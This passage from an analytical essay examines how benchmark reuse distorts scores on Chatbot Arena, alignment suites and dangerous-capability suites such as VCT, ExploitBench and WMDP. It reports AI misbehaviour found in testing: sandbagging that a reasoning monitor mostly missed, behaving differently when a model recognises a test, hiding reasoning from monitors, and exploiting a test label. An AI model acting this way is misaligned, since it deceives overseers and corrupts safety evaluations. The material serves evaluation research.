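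The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point difference, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

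Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that even this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes up real differences in quality between variants with luck in the winner's rating. Arena counts only the luck as bias, because it considers helping a company find its better variants part of a benchmark's job.

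A rough calculation supports Arena on how much luck affects ratings. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point in win rate equals about 7 rating points. After $n$ votes, the standard error of the win rate is $50/\sqrt n$ percentage points, so a rating has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of 27 identical variants would typically be rated 2 standard errors too high, which is about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000. That can change a model's rank by several places, but it is far below 100 points.

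New votes can correct a rating that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the model was adapted to the tastes of Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained models on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the result does not measure a gain on the live leaderboard. The training still clearly helped much more on one kind of test than on others.

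Even an accurate leaderboard rating can also be misleading if users get a different model from the one rated, as happened with Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the Llama 4 entry on its leaderboard was an experimental version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly released version.

Arena also replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and were open to every company. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, still allows companies to test several variants privately. But if a company tested a model before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. If a model enters the leaderboard before its public release, the company must also confirm in writing that it will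 release the identical model. These rules address lucky ratings and substituted models, but not training on Arena-style requests.

### Pretrained time series models

Until recently, time series researchers trained a separate classifier on each dataset's own training series, so test series could leak in only through faulty splits. Many now start from a model pretrained on a large collection of series that may include the benchmarks. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) think pretraining collections probably include many older datasets for forecasting, where a model predicts a series' future values. They built a benchmark called TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used.

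A leak does more direct harm in forecasting than in classification. The answer to a forecasting question is the next stretch of the series, so a model trained on the full series has trained on the answer. In the UCR and UEA classification archives, the answer is a label, so a model pretrained on the series without labels can learn their shapes but not their classes. Copies of a time series are harder to find than copies of a text, because rescaling or resampling a series changes every number in it.

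In *TIMEE*, Küken, Hoo and colleagues (2026) avoid leaked series by pretraining a model on 7 million artificial classification tasks. The model uses the labelled training series of a new dataset to classify the test series without further training. On the 128 UCR datasets, it ranked first among the compared methods by AUC and third by accuracy, and these results cannot come from memorised UCR series. However, artificial data do not prevent adaptive reuse, because designers can still keep changes to the data-generating program that raise their UCR scores.

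## Fixed alignment suites: when reuse makes a model look safer

Alignment suites use fixed test items to measure whether a language model refuses harmful requests, answers honestly, avoids prejudice, or stays within limits when it works as an agent. Companies use the scores to help decide whether a model is safe enough to release or buy, so a model's absolute score matters as well as its rank. Contamination and tuning can inflate these scores, as they do in mathematics and coding, and make a model look safer than it is.

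### Contents and scoring

Many suites consist of harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls these "refusal benchmarks" and defines them as questions whose only safe response is a refusal. It uses SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk. HarmBench, also widely used, lists 410 behaviours that break laws or norms.

AILuminate, from the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons, is much larger. Its first full version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Some prompts ask for harmful help directly, and others add an excuse, for instance that the user is a safety researcher. A group of language models judges each response. The score is the violation rate, which is the share of responses that break the rules. The grade depends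 on how this rate compares with that of a reference system based on the two best-scoring small open models. A system earns "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate and "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less.

TruthfulQA measures honesty with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. BBQ tests for social bias with questions that often lack the information needed to answer them, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. MACHIAVELLI puts a model into text adventure games and records how much harm it does and how much power it seeks.

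System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, still include similar tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, working as an agent, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

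Tests that use a single, plainly harmful request seem closest to their ceiling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A high score on plain requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles deliberate attacks.

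### How tuning to known prompts misleads

Suppose an older model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, whether they are in the suite or new. Its developers study its failures on the suite and train the next model to handle those prompts better. The new model fails on 2% of the suite's prompts and 6% of new ones. The failure rate has fallen by 8 percentage points on the suite but only 4 on new prompts, so the suite overstates progress by 4 points. If users send a million requests like the new prompts, the model will give 60,000 harmful answers, rather than the 20,000 expected from its suite score.

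Refusal suites are especially easy to learn because the correct response to every item is to refuse. A leaked harmful request is therefore useful without an answer key, whereas a leaked maths problem is of limited use without its solution. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so developers also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

This kind of learning can carry over to new prompts without making the model much safer. A model may learn to refuse requests written in the style of the suite. It then refuses fresh prompts in that style too, so comparing old and fresh prompts shows no inflation, but someone who words the request differently may still get an answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which an automatic search made prompts that elicit harmful behaviour more effective, from 8% to 78% in fewer than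 five steps.

A safety score inflated by only a percentage point or so can also hide a large share of a model's failures. Suppose that 20 checkpoints of a model would each fail on 2% of new prompts, and that a developer keeps the one that scores best on a fixed set of 410 prompts. Each checkpoint should fail about 8 times, but if their errors are independent, the best will typically fail only 3 or 4 times. Its measured safety score is then about 99.2% instead of 98%, and its measured failure rate is less than half the true rate. If the correlation between the checkpoints' errors were 0.8, the best would fail about 6 times.

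### The four protective conditions

Image benchmarks remained useful through years of reuse because their test sets were large, the competing models made similar errors, no model trained on the test items, and each method got one score for the whole test. Alignment suites only partly meet these conditions.

AILuminate's official set has 12,000 prompts, so choosing the best of 20 checkpoints on it would lower an apparent failure rate of 2% only to about 1.8%. HarmBench and TruthfulQA are far smaller, so the same selection could change their scores more. AILuminate also grades each hazard separately on 1,000 prompts, and a system can earn "Excellent" with one violation but not with two.

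There is less evidence on whether models fail on the same prompts. Versions of one model probably do, since they share most of their training. But PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked against one AI system were often less effective against others. Its comparison covered only three systems. If the pattern holds more widely, shared errors give less protection when different companies' models compete.

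Public suites fail the condition on training data. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated how well 26 benchmarks guard against loss of reliability over time. On a scale from 0 to 100, TruthfulQA, BBQ and the moral judgement test ETHICS scored 0 for longevity, and AILuminate scored 75. The ratings are expert estimates of how much each precaution reduces a risk, not measurements of inflation. Some of the raters also helped create AILuminate. Five raters independently rated BBQ and agreed fully on only 117 of 196 precautions.

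The last condition mostly holds, because a language model normally takes the whole suite with the same settings. The score still applies only to the particular combination of model, instructions and filters tested. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so a score obtained with them could make the model look safer than it is in a product without them. MLCommons therefore forbids companies to advertise a result for a system whose instructions or safety features differ from those in the test. It also discourages tuning a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and violations can lead to a permanent ban.

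### Familiar prompts against fresh ones

The most informative measurement concerns honesty. Haimes and colleagues found that models scored up to 16 points higher on public TruthfulQA questions than on newly written ones. Whether contamination or tuning caused them, gaps this large matter because developers use the test as evidence of truthfulness.

Evidence on refusals is weaker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that ten models that screen requests for harmful content all did worse on new prompts than on public ones. But the new prompts used different kinds of attack, and the public set seems to have included harmless conversations, so the drop could reflect harder prompts rather than familiarity with the old ones.

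Translating an old prompt quickly makes it look new, but it also changes the test. A model may refuse less often in Hindi because it has had less safety training in Hindi, even if the English original was never in its training data. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) matches the content of requests in English and five Indic languages across three model families. This design is good for studying the effect of language, but it cannot separate that effect from familiarity with published prompts.

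Developers also test new models on fresh material. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests taken from real use or written by people hired to provoke failures. Astra gave safer responses and refused fewer harmless requests. This is better evidence of progress than a higher score on an old public set. But the comparison didn't include a matched old set, so it doesn't measure how much the old scores were inflated.

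AILuminate would allow a much cleaner comparison of practice and official scores. MLCommons drew its 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official prompts at random from one pool, so the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance. Developers can request the practice set, a tenth of which is public, while the official set is confidential. If a system violates the rules on about 2% of prompts, the difference between its two scores has a 95% margin of error of only 0.35 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues omit all systems' scores from their paper because the published results may change, so the paper doesn't show whether practice scores are inflated.

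Even this comparison would miss one form of adaptation. MLCommons offers an online practice test that uses the official judge, through its developer guide *Technical Users*. A company could use the test to learn which responses the judge accepts, then improve its model's score on both sets without making the model safer. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer who had the judge could filter out every response it would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score. MLCommons therefore keeps the judge secret, but developers can still learn something about it from repeated practice scores.

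MLCommons trained parts of the judge on responses to practice prompts, so it may also be more accurate on those than on responses to official prompts. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's mistakes the largest source of error they have observed, and they deliberately made it more likely to mark a safe response as unsafe than to mark a harmful one as safe.

A good experiment would deal with both problems in four steps:

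1. Choose several pairs of older and newer models from the same companies, including some older models whose training ended before the practice prompts were available.
2. Score every model on the practice set and the official set, with the same instructions and filters.
3. Have people judge a random sample of responses from both sets, without knowing which model or set each one came from.
4. Subtract each older model's gap between the two sets from the newer model's gap.

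With failure rates of about 2%, the inflation estimate from one pair would have a margin of error of about 0.5 points, before allowing for judge errors. Using several pairs would narrow that margin. The experiment would measure the effect of access to the practice prompts, but not whether either set of prompts resembles what real users ask.

### Keeping a hidden prompt hidden

Testing a company's model normally means sending the prompts to the company's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues explain in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every such request gives the company a chance to record the test item. A hidden test set can therefore become familiar to the company through use, even if everyone intends to keep it secret.

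*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tried a technical solution with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google sent its model and the evaluator sent its prompts, both encrypted, to a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory outsiders cannot read. Before sending anything, both sides checked a signed fingerprint of the software inside. The model answered the prompts in the enclave, so neither side saw what the other had sent. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed before.

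The paper reports no safety scores, so the trial shows that such a test is possible but not whether the model does worse on unseen prompts. The protection was also incomplete because the evaluator could not inspect all of Google's code and the check on the enclave relied on Google's own services.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise even fresh prompts as a test, for example because the scenario is artificial or the request is unusually blunt, and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It complicates comparisons between old and new prompts, because the two sets may differ in how test-like they look.

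Suppose that a model fails on 1% of prompts when it recognises a test and on 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the old prompts and 40% of the new ones, its failure rates are

$$0.8\times1\%+0.2\times5\%=1.8\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.4\times1\%+0.6\times5\%=3.4\%.$$

The safety score drops by 1.6 points even though the model has memorised nothing. If the model recognised 80% of the new prompts too, the score would not drop, but both scores would understate the 5% failure rate in ordinary use. Testing on fresh prompts can therefore exaggerate the effect of reuse or fail to reveal a much larger problem.

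There is good evidence that models can tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. A probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it when responding.

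Studies disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test in their written reasoning refused more often and got inflated safety scores. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also finds more refusals when models recognise a test, but treats the link as a correlation. The most blatant requests may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give stronger evidence that recognition itself affects behaviour. In one experiment that the neuron-level study cites, changing the signals associated with test recognition changed how often the model complied with harmful requests.

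By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, meaning the difference in how often they comply in the two settings. It also cites a finding that when a model's reasoning states that it recognises a test, this has limited effect on its behaviour. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that only one of 15 correlations between its measures was significant. A model that can label a transcript as a test may not change its behaviour when it is being tested, so one result can't be used to infer the other.

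Training text can also prepare a model for a test without containing any test item. Research papers and news stories describe well-known scenarios and explain which behaviour counts as a failure. Training on them might inflate a model's score on both the original scenarios and newly written ones of the same kind. It could also lower the score, since many such stories describe AI systems misbehaving.

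It therefore matters whether developers wrote a test before or after training the model. In a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarifies which alignment tests it built after training and explains how training relates to a honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Items from a test built after training cannot have been in the training data, but descriptions of similar tests may have been. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

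### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise on both old and fresh items because the model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put every test on the same scale. They then gave each model a capability score, a weighted sum of its results, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

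| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 79% |
| BBQ, enough information given | Answering correctly about people | 77% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −31% |
| BBQ, too little information given | Avoiding stereotypes | −37% |
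| MACHIAVELLI | Behaviour in games | −50% |
| Sycophancy test | Not echoing the user's view | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability more closely than those tests typically tracked each other. Ren and colleagues found similarly strong correlations with general capability in about half the safety tests they studied. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress in safety research.

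This problem lies in what the test measures, as with the UCR task of telling pigs apart, and fresh questions of the same type would not reveal it. Reuse may still add to the correlation. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that contamination inflates scores more in larger models, so some of the larger models' advantage on a public test such as TruthfulQA could come from memorization.

The correlations also depend on which models Ren and colleagues compared. Their sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. Capability can easily dominate a ranking across that wide a range. The correlation could be much weaker among today's leading models. With only 26 models, a correlation between about −39% and 39% is hard to distinguish from zero, so the figures for jailbreaks and for BBQ questions with too little information are not good evidence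 that those kinds of safety decline as models improve.

A safety score that correlates strongly with general capability can still be useful to a buyer, who wants a model that avoids false statements and may not care whether better safety training or greater capability produced it. The correlation matters more to researchers and funders who want to know whether a safety method works. They could find out by holding the model fixed and changing only the method, but Ren and colleagues argue that rules requiring this are weak because later researchers tend to ignore them. They recommend designing tests that separate safety from capability and reporting the correlation for each new test.

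Developers now often report refusals of harmless requests alongside refusals of harmful ones, which exposes models that look safe only because they refuse too much. GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this may be because a more capable model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, even without a better safety method.

### The case for keeping fixed suites

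Fixed suites remain useful for checking whether an update has made a model worse. Suppose a developer runs the same 12,000 prompts before and after a change, and 60 responses become unsafe while 20 become safe. The rise of 40 failures has a standard error of about $\sqrt{60+20}\approx9$, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Using a different set of 12,000 prompts for each run would make the comparison much noisier. The test also takes little effort, because a program can run and judge it after every change.

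Outsiders can inspect and rerun a public suite, while users of a hidden one have to trust the organisation that keeps it. Truong and colleagues propose hiding the test items but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. This protects the items better, but outsiders still cannot check individual prompts for mistakes.

Replacing prompts also makes scores from different years harder to compare. MLCommons (2026) plans to retire AILuminate prompts when they no longer distinguish between systems, and to keep the balance of hazards and difficulty stable as it adds new ones. Its rules already require companies to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete, but allow developers to keep an old version for internal comparisons.

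Low scores on a familiar suite are more reliable than high ones. Tuning and contamination usually make a model look safer, so a model that still gives harmful answers to well-known prompts very probably has a real problem, provided the judge graded those answers correctly. A near-perfect score on the same prompts mainly rules out gross failures.

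## Fixed dangerous-capability suites: errors in both directions

Reusing an alignment suite usually makes a model look safer than it is, but reusing a dangerous-capability suite can cause errors in either direction. Dangerous-capability suites test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyber attack, so a higher score means more danger. Leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, while training aimed at the known questions can make it look less dangerous.

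### How scores lead to safeguards

Developers' safety policies define capability levels that call for extra protection. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the High level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI compares the model's score on each suite with an "indicative threshold", in several cases the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra passed the threshold on three of the four High suites and on none of the four Critical ones. OpenAI applied High safeguards because of the first result and used the second to support its claim that Astra lacks Critical capability.

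Anthropic's policy distinguishes CB-1 models, which could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, from CB-2 models, which could substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 but not CB-2. The company admits that nobody can be fully confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. Suite scores are only part of its evidence, which also includes expert red teaming, where specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

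| Suite | Size | Human reference | Scores in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 questions | Virologists average 22.1% | Astra 55.8%, Mythos 5.1 58% |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set | 60 questions | 80%, from the most common expert answers | Astra 63.3%, or 90.0% with refusals counted as correct |
| ExploitBench | 41 software bugs | None given | Astra 100%, Mythos 5.1 74% of steps per attempt |

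The VCT, from the nonprofit SecureBio, tests knowledge of how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model must select all the true ones and no others. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Some developers report results for only part of the suite. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 questions with images, out of 279 in the version it describes, so its results are not comparable with those in the table. The report also cautions that the VCT measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

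ExploitBench uses known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets the faulty code and its patch, and must turn the bug into an attack. A program checks 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker chooses.

### The sign of each error

| What happens | Score | Danger | Does reuse cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers leak into the training data | Too high | Overstated | Yes |
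| Developers remove the knowledge that known questions test | Too low | Understated | Yes |
| The model refuses, and refusals count as wrong | Too low | Understated | Only if refusal training targets known items |
| The model refuses, and refusals count as correct | Too high | Overstated | Only if refusal training targets known items |
| Testers use weak prompts or tools | Too low | Understated | No |
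| The model deliberately holds back | Too low | Understated | No |

Opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model would answer 60% of new four-choice questions correctly. If it has memorised a random fifth of the suite, its score rises to 68%. If unlearning has instead reduced it to guessing on a fifth of the questions, its score falls to 53%. If both happen on different fifths, it scores 61%, close to its score on new questions even though its results on two fifths of the suite are distorted.

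OpenAI believes that leaks may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, then recalled a different V8 bug from 2024 and used it to take control. Mythos 5.1 may have had the same advantage, since its training data run to June 2026 and the benchmark's paper appeared in May. OpenAI therefore built a version from bugs disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still achieved full control on these new bugs far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and memory can't explain that gain. It also discovered two unknown bugs in the process.

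In the same document, OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute raised a similar doubt about its own test of Astra. The institute measured how hard a maths problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, an ability that could help a model evade monitoring. It estimated that Astra can solve problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate.

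Refusals can raise or lower the result, depending on how testers count them. Astra scored 63.3% on the tacit-knowledge set, or 38 out of 60. Its adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct, was 90.0%, or 54 out of 60, so it refused about 16 questions. If testers leave those out, as SecureBio does, the score is 38 out of 44, or 86.4%. Astra is therefore below the 80% threshold if refusals count as wrong and above it under the other two rules. If it had answered all 16, it would have needed to get 10 right to reach the threshold.

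Counting refusals as wrong can hide progress. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 69% on what appears to be the same set, using the most common of ten answers. Astra's raw score is lower, which would make it look less knowledgeable than a model two years older. Counting refusals as correct instead makes a model look more capable after extra refusal training. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large jumps mostly to such training. Excluding refusals may leave an easier set of questions. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of a test on dangerous human pathogens, so its high score comes from less than a tenth of the questions.

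Weak prompting would distort scores on fresh items as much as on reused ones. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 of the 16 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the test program prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early, the average rose to 12.6. A model can also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on 400 dangerous-knowledge questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes.

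### WMDP, a measure that became a target

Those 400 questions came from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) with 4,157 four-choice questions written by experts. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives its later size as 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a step towards it, because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers.

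Li and colleagues designed WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Their unlearning method, CUT, disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and keeps that activity close to the original on harmless text. Researchers count unlearning as successful if the WMDP score falls towards 25%, the level expected from guessing, while scores on general tests do not fall much. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still uses this criterion.

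The two uses conflict. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to use what it knows. Their claim about low scores is sound for a model not trained against WMDP. After unlearning on the same topics, a low score may mean only that the model no longer shows its knowledge on these questions.

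In an extreme case, the score falls but the knowledge certainly remains. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The method lowers the score on the cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the redirection.

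For methods that do change the weights, researchers test whether a little further training brings the knowledge back. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) uses NPO, a standard unlearning method, to reduce Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions to 26%. Three passes of retraining on the removed material raise it to 51%, and in another test, retraining on 60 examples raises it to 63%. On all 1,273 questions, a rise of 37 points would mean about 470 more correct answers. Sixty examples are unlikely to teach that much from scratch, so the model had probably kept much of the knowledge. With a newer method from the same paper, accuracy reaches only 36% after retraining on the same 60 examples.

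Retraining on one part of the material and testing on another gives clearer evidence, because the retraining can't supply the answers directly. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divides WMDP into two parts and removes them from the model in stages. Retraining on part A gives recovery rates between 0.92 and 1.35 on part B, where a rate of about 1 means the lost accuracy has returned. Retraining on B gives rates between 0.26 and 0.82 on A, so the layered removal protects A better than B.

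In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), even training unlearned models on general Wikipedia text restores some of their WMDP score, although they stay well below their original level. Such text contains very little about weapons, so the recovered knowledge was probably still in the model. The knowledge that did not return could have been lost or more deeply suppressed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates.

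A failure to relearn does not prove that the knowledge is gone either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found almost no recovery in models that unlearning had barely changed, because they had lost almost nothing. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B also recovered at most 1.2 points, but unlearning had damaged them so badly that they lost far more than hazardous knowledge.

How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. If the weights are public, a low WMDP score after unlearning is weak evidence of what an attacker could get out of the model. If users can reach the model only through a company's servers and can't train it further, the low score may be a fair measure of what they can obtain, at least with questions like those in the suite.

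### Forty tasks near a threshold

Many cyber suites have only a few dozen tasks. Suppose that a suite has 40, that the threshold is 50%, and that a model would solve 45% of new tasks of the same kind. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{40}}=7.9\text{ points},$$

so the 95% margin is about 15 points either way. The model will reach the threshold by luck about 32% of the time. A model that would solve 55% of new tasks will miss it about 21% of the time.

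Testers often try several setups, with different prompts, tools or time limits, and report the highest score. This is reasonable because an attacker would also look for the best setup, and OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. But the highest of $k$ scores is also partly due to luck. The table assumes that all setups are equally good.

| Setups tried | Average of the reported score | Chance of reaching 50% |
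|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | 32% |
| Best of five, correlation 0.8 | 49% | 52% |
| Best of five, independent errors | 54% | 85% |

A developer who tries five setups will therefore trigger safeguards more often than one who tries a single setup, even if their models are equally capable. In practice, some setups are better than others, and the part of the increase due to a better setup is real.

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The 90% figure applies to an attacker who can retry freely, and the 59% figure to one who gets a single chance. A policy with a 75% threshold would need to state which figure counts, because one is above the threshold and the other is below it.

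Several of OpenAI's biology results are also close enough to their thresholds for sampling error to matter. Astra's only score below a High threshold was 45.4%, with refusals counted as correct, on 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. The threshold is 54%, which is within the margin of error of about 9 points. On the tacit-knowledge set, Astra scored 86.4% with refusals excluded, but the margin of error is about 10 points, so the score is not clearly above the 80% threshold. The thresholds are uncertain too. For a suite of 156 troubleshooting questions, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of just 12 experts' scores, which depends heavily on two or three people.

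The VCT is large enough to avoid most of this, but the test software can still change the result. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order even though neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful for CB-1, and since both models score more than twice the expert average, the decision would be the same either way.

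### When every model passes

A low score is useful evidence if a dangerous model would rarely get one. Let $C$ mean that a model has the dangerous capability. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{not }C\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid C)}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{not }C)}.$$

Suppose that 90% of models without a dangerous capability score below the suite's threshold, and only 5% of models with it do. A low score then divides the odds that a model has the capability by 18. As models get better at exam questions in general, perhaps 95% of those without the capability score above the threshold, along with 99% of those with it. A high score then multiplies the odds by 1.04, which is almost no evidence of danger. The suite can no longer support a claim of safety either, because hardly any new model scores below the threshold.

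This can happen well before scores approach 100%. The best models still get more than 40% of the VCT wrong, so the test can distinguish between them. But they passed the expert average long ago, so a developer learns nothing new about whether CB-1 safeguards are necessary when another model passes it too.

Developers have responded by replacing suites. OpenAI retired two older cyber suites because their scores had saturated, and is considering retiring two of its four High biology suites. Anthropic replaced CyberGym, which tested whether models could reproduce known bugs, with ExploitGym, whose 869 tasks require a working attack. For its Critical level, OpenAI now uses outside laboratories' unpublished results, which are unlikely to have leaked. Astra scored 0.42, against a provisional threshold of 0.75, on a suite about how well bat coronaviruses enter cells with receptors from different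 mammals. OpenAI admits that setting such thresholds is difficult, and relied partly on a survey of 14 experts.

A harder suite can also produce low scores for reasons other than a lack of skill. In a protein suite that OpenAI is retiring, each task had five candidate molecules, exactly one of which would bind to the target. Astra scored 0%, although picking one candidate at random would score about 20%. OpenAI had not told the model how many candidates would bind, but some earlier checkpoints worked it out from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". Astra's 0% is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the underlying skill.

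The other response is to apply safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI calls its High classification of Astra precautionary and says laboratory studies with people might eventually overturn it.

### Help given to people on real tasks

The policies are about what a person could do with a model's help, but suites measure what the model can answer. The most direct measure of that help is uplift, the difference in results between people who have the model and similar people who don't. To test GPT-4o, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, randomly assigning them to use the internet, the released model, or a version trained not to refuse. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but written answers are only indirect evidence of what people could do in a laboratory.

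Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 come closer to a real project. Five teams, each pairing biologists with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the three teams of general microbiologists from the two that included plant disease specialists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Because no team worked without it, the exercise collected opinions about uplift but did not measure it.

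Expert red teamers were less impressed by Mythos 5.1 than its VCT score would suggest. On a scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave it a median rating of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. They described a strong research assistant that rarely had new ideas, made errors of scale, and gave yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. The model appears to fall far short of replacing a virologist, even though it scored more than twice as high as virologists on questions about their own work.

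Human uplift studies avoid most effects of reuse because organisers can set each group a new task, but their small size makes them imprecise. With 20 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the measured uplift has a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Such a study can miss an effect that would matter a great deal, so finding no effect is weak evidence of safety.

### Are false alarms harmless?

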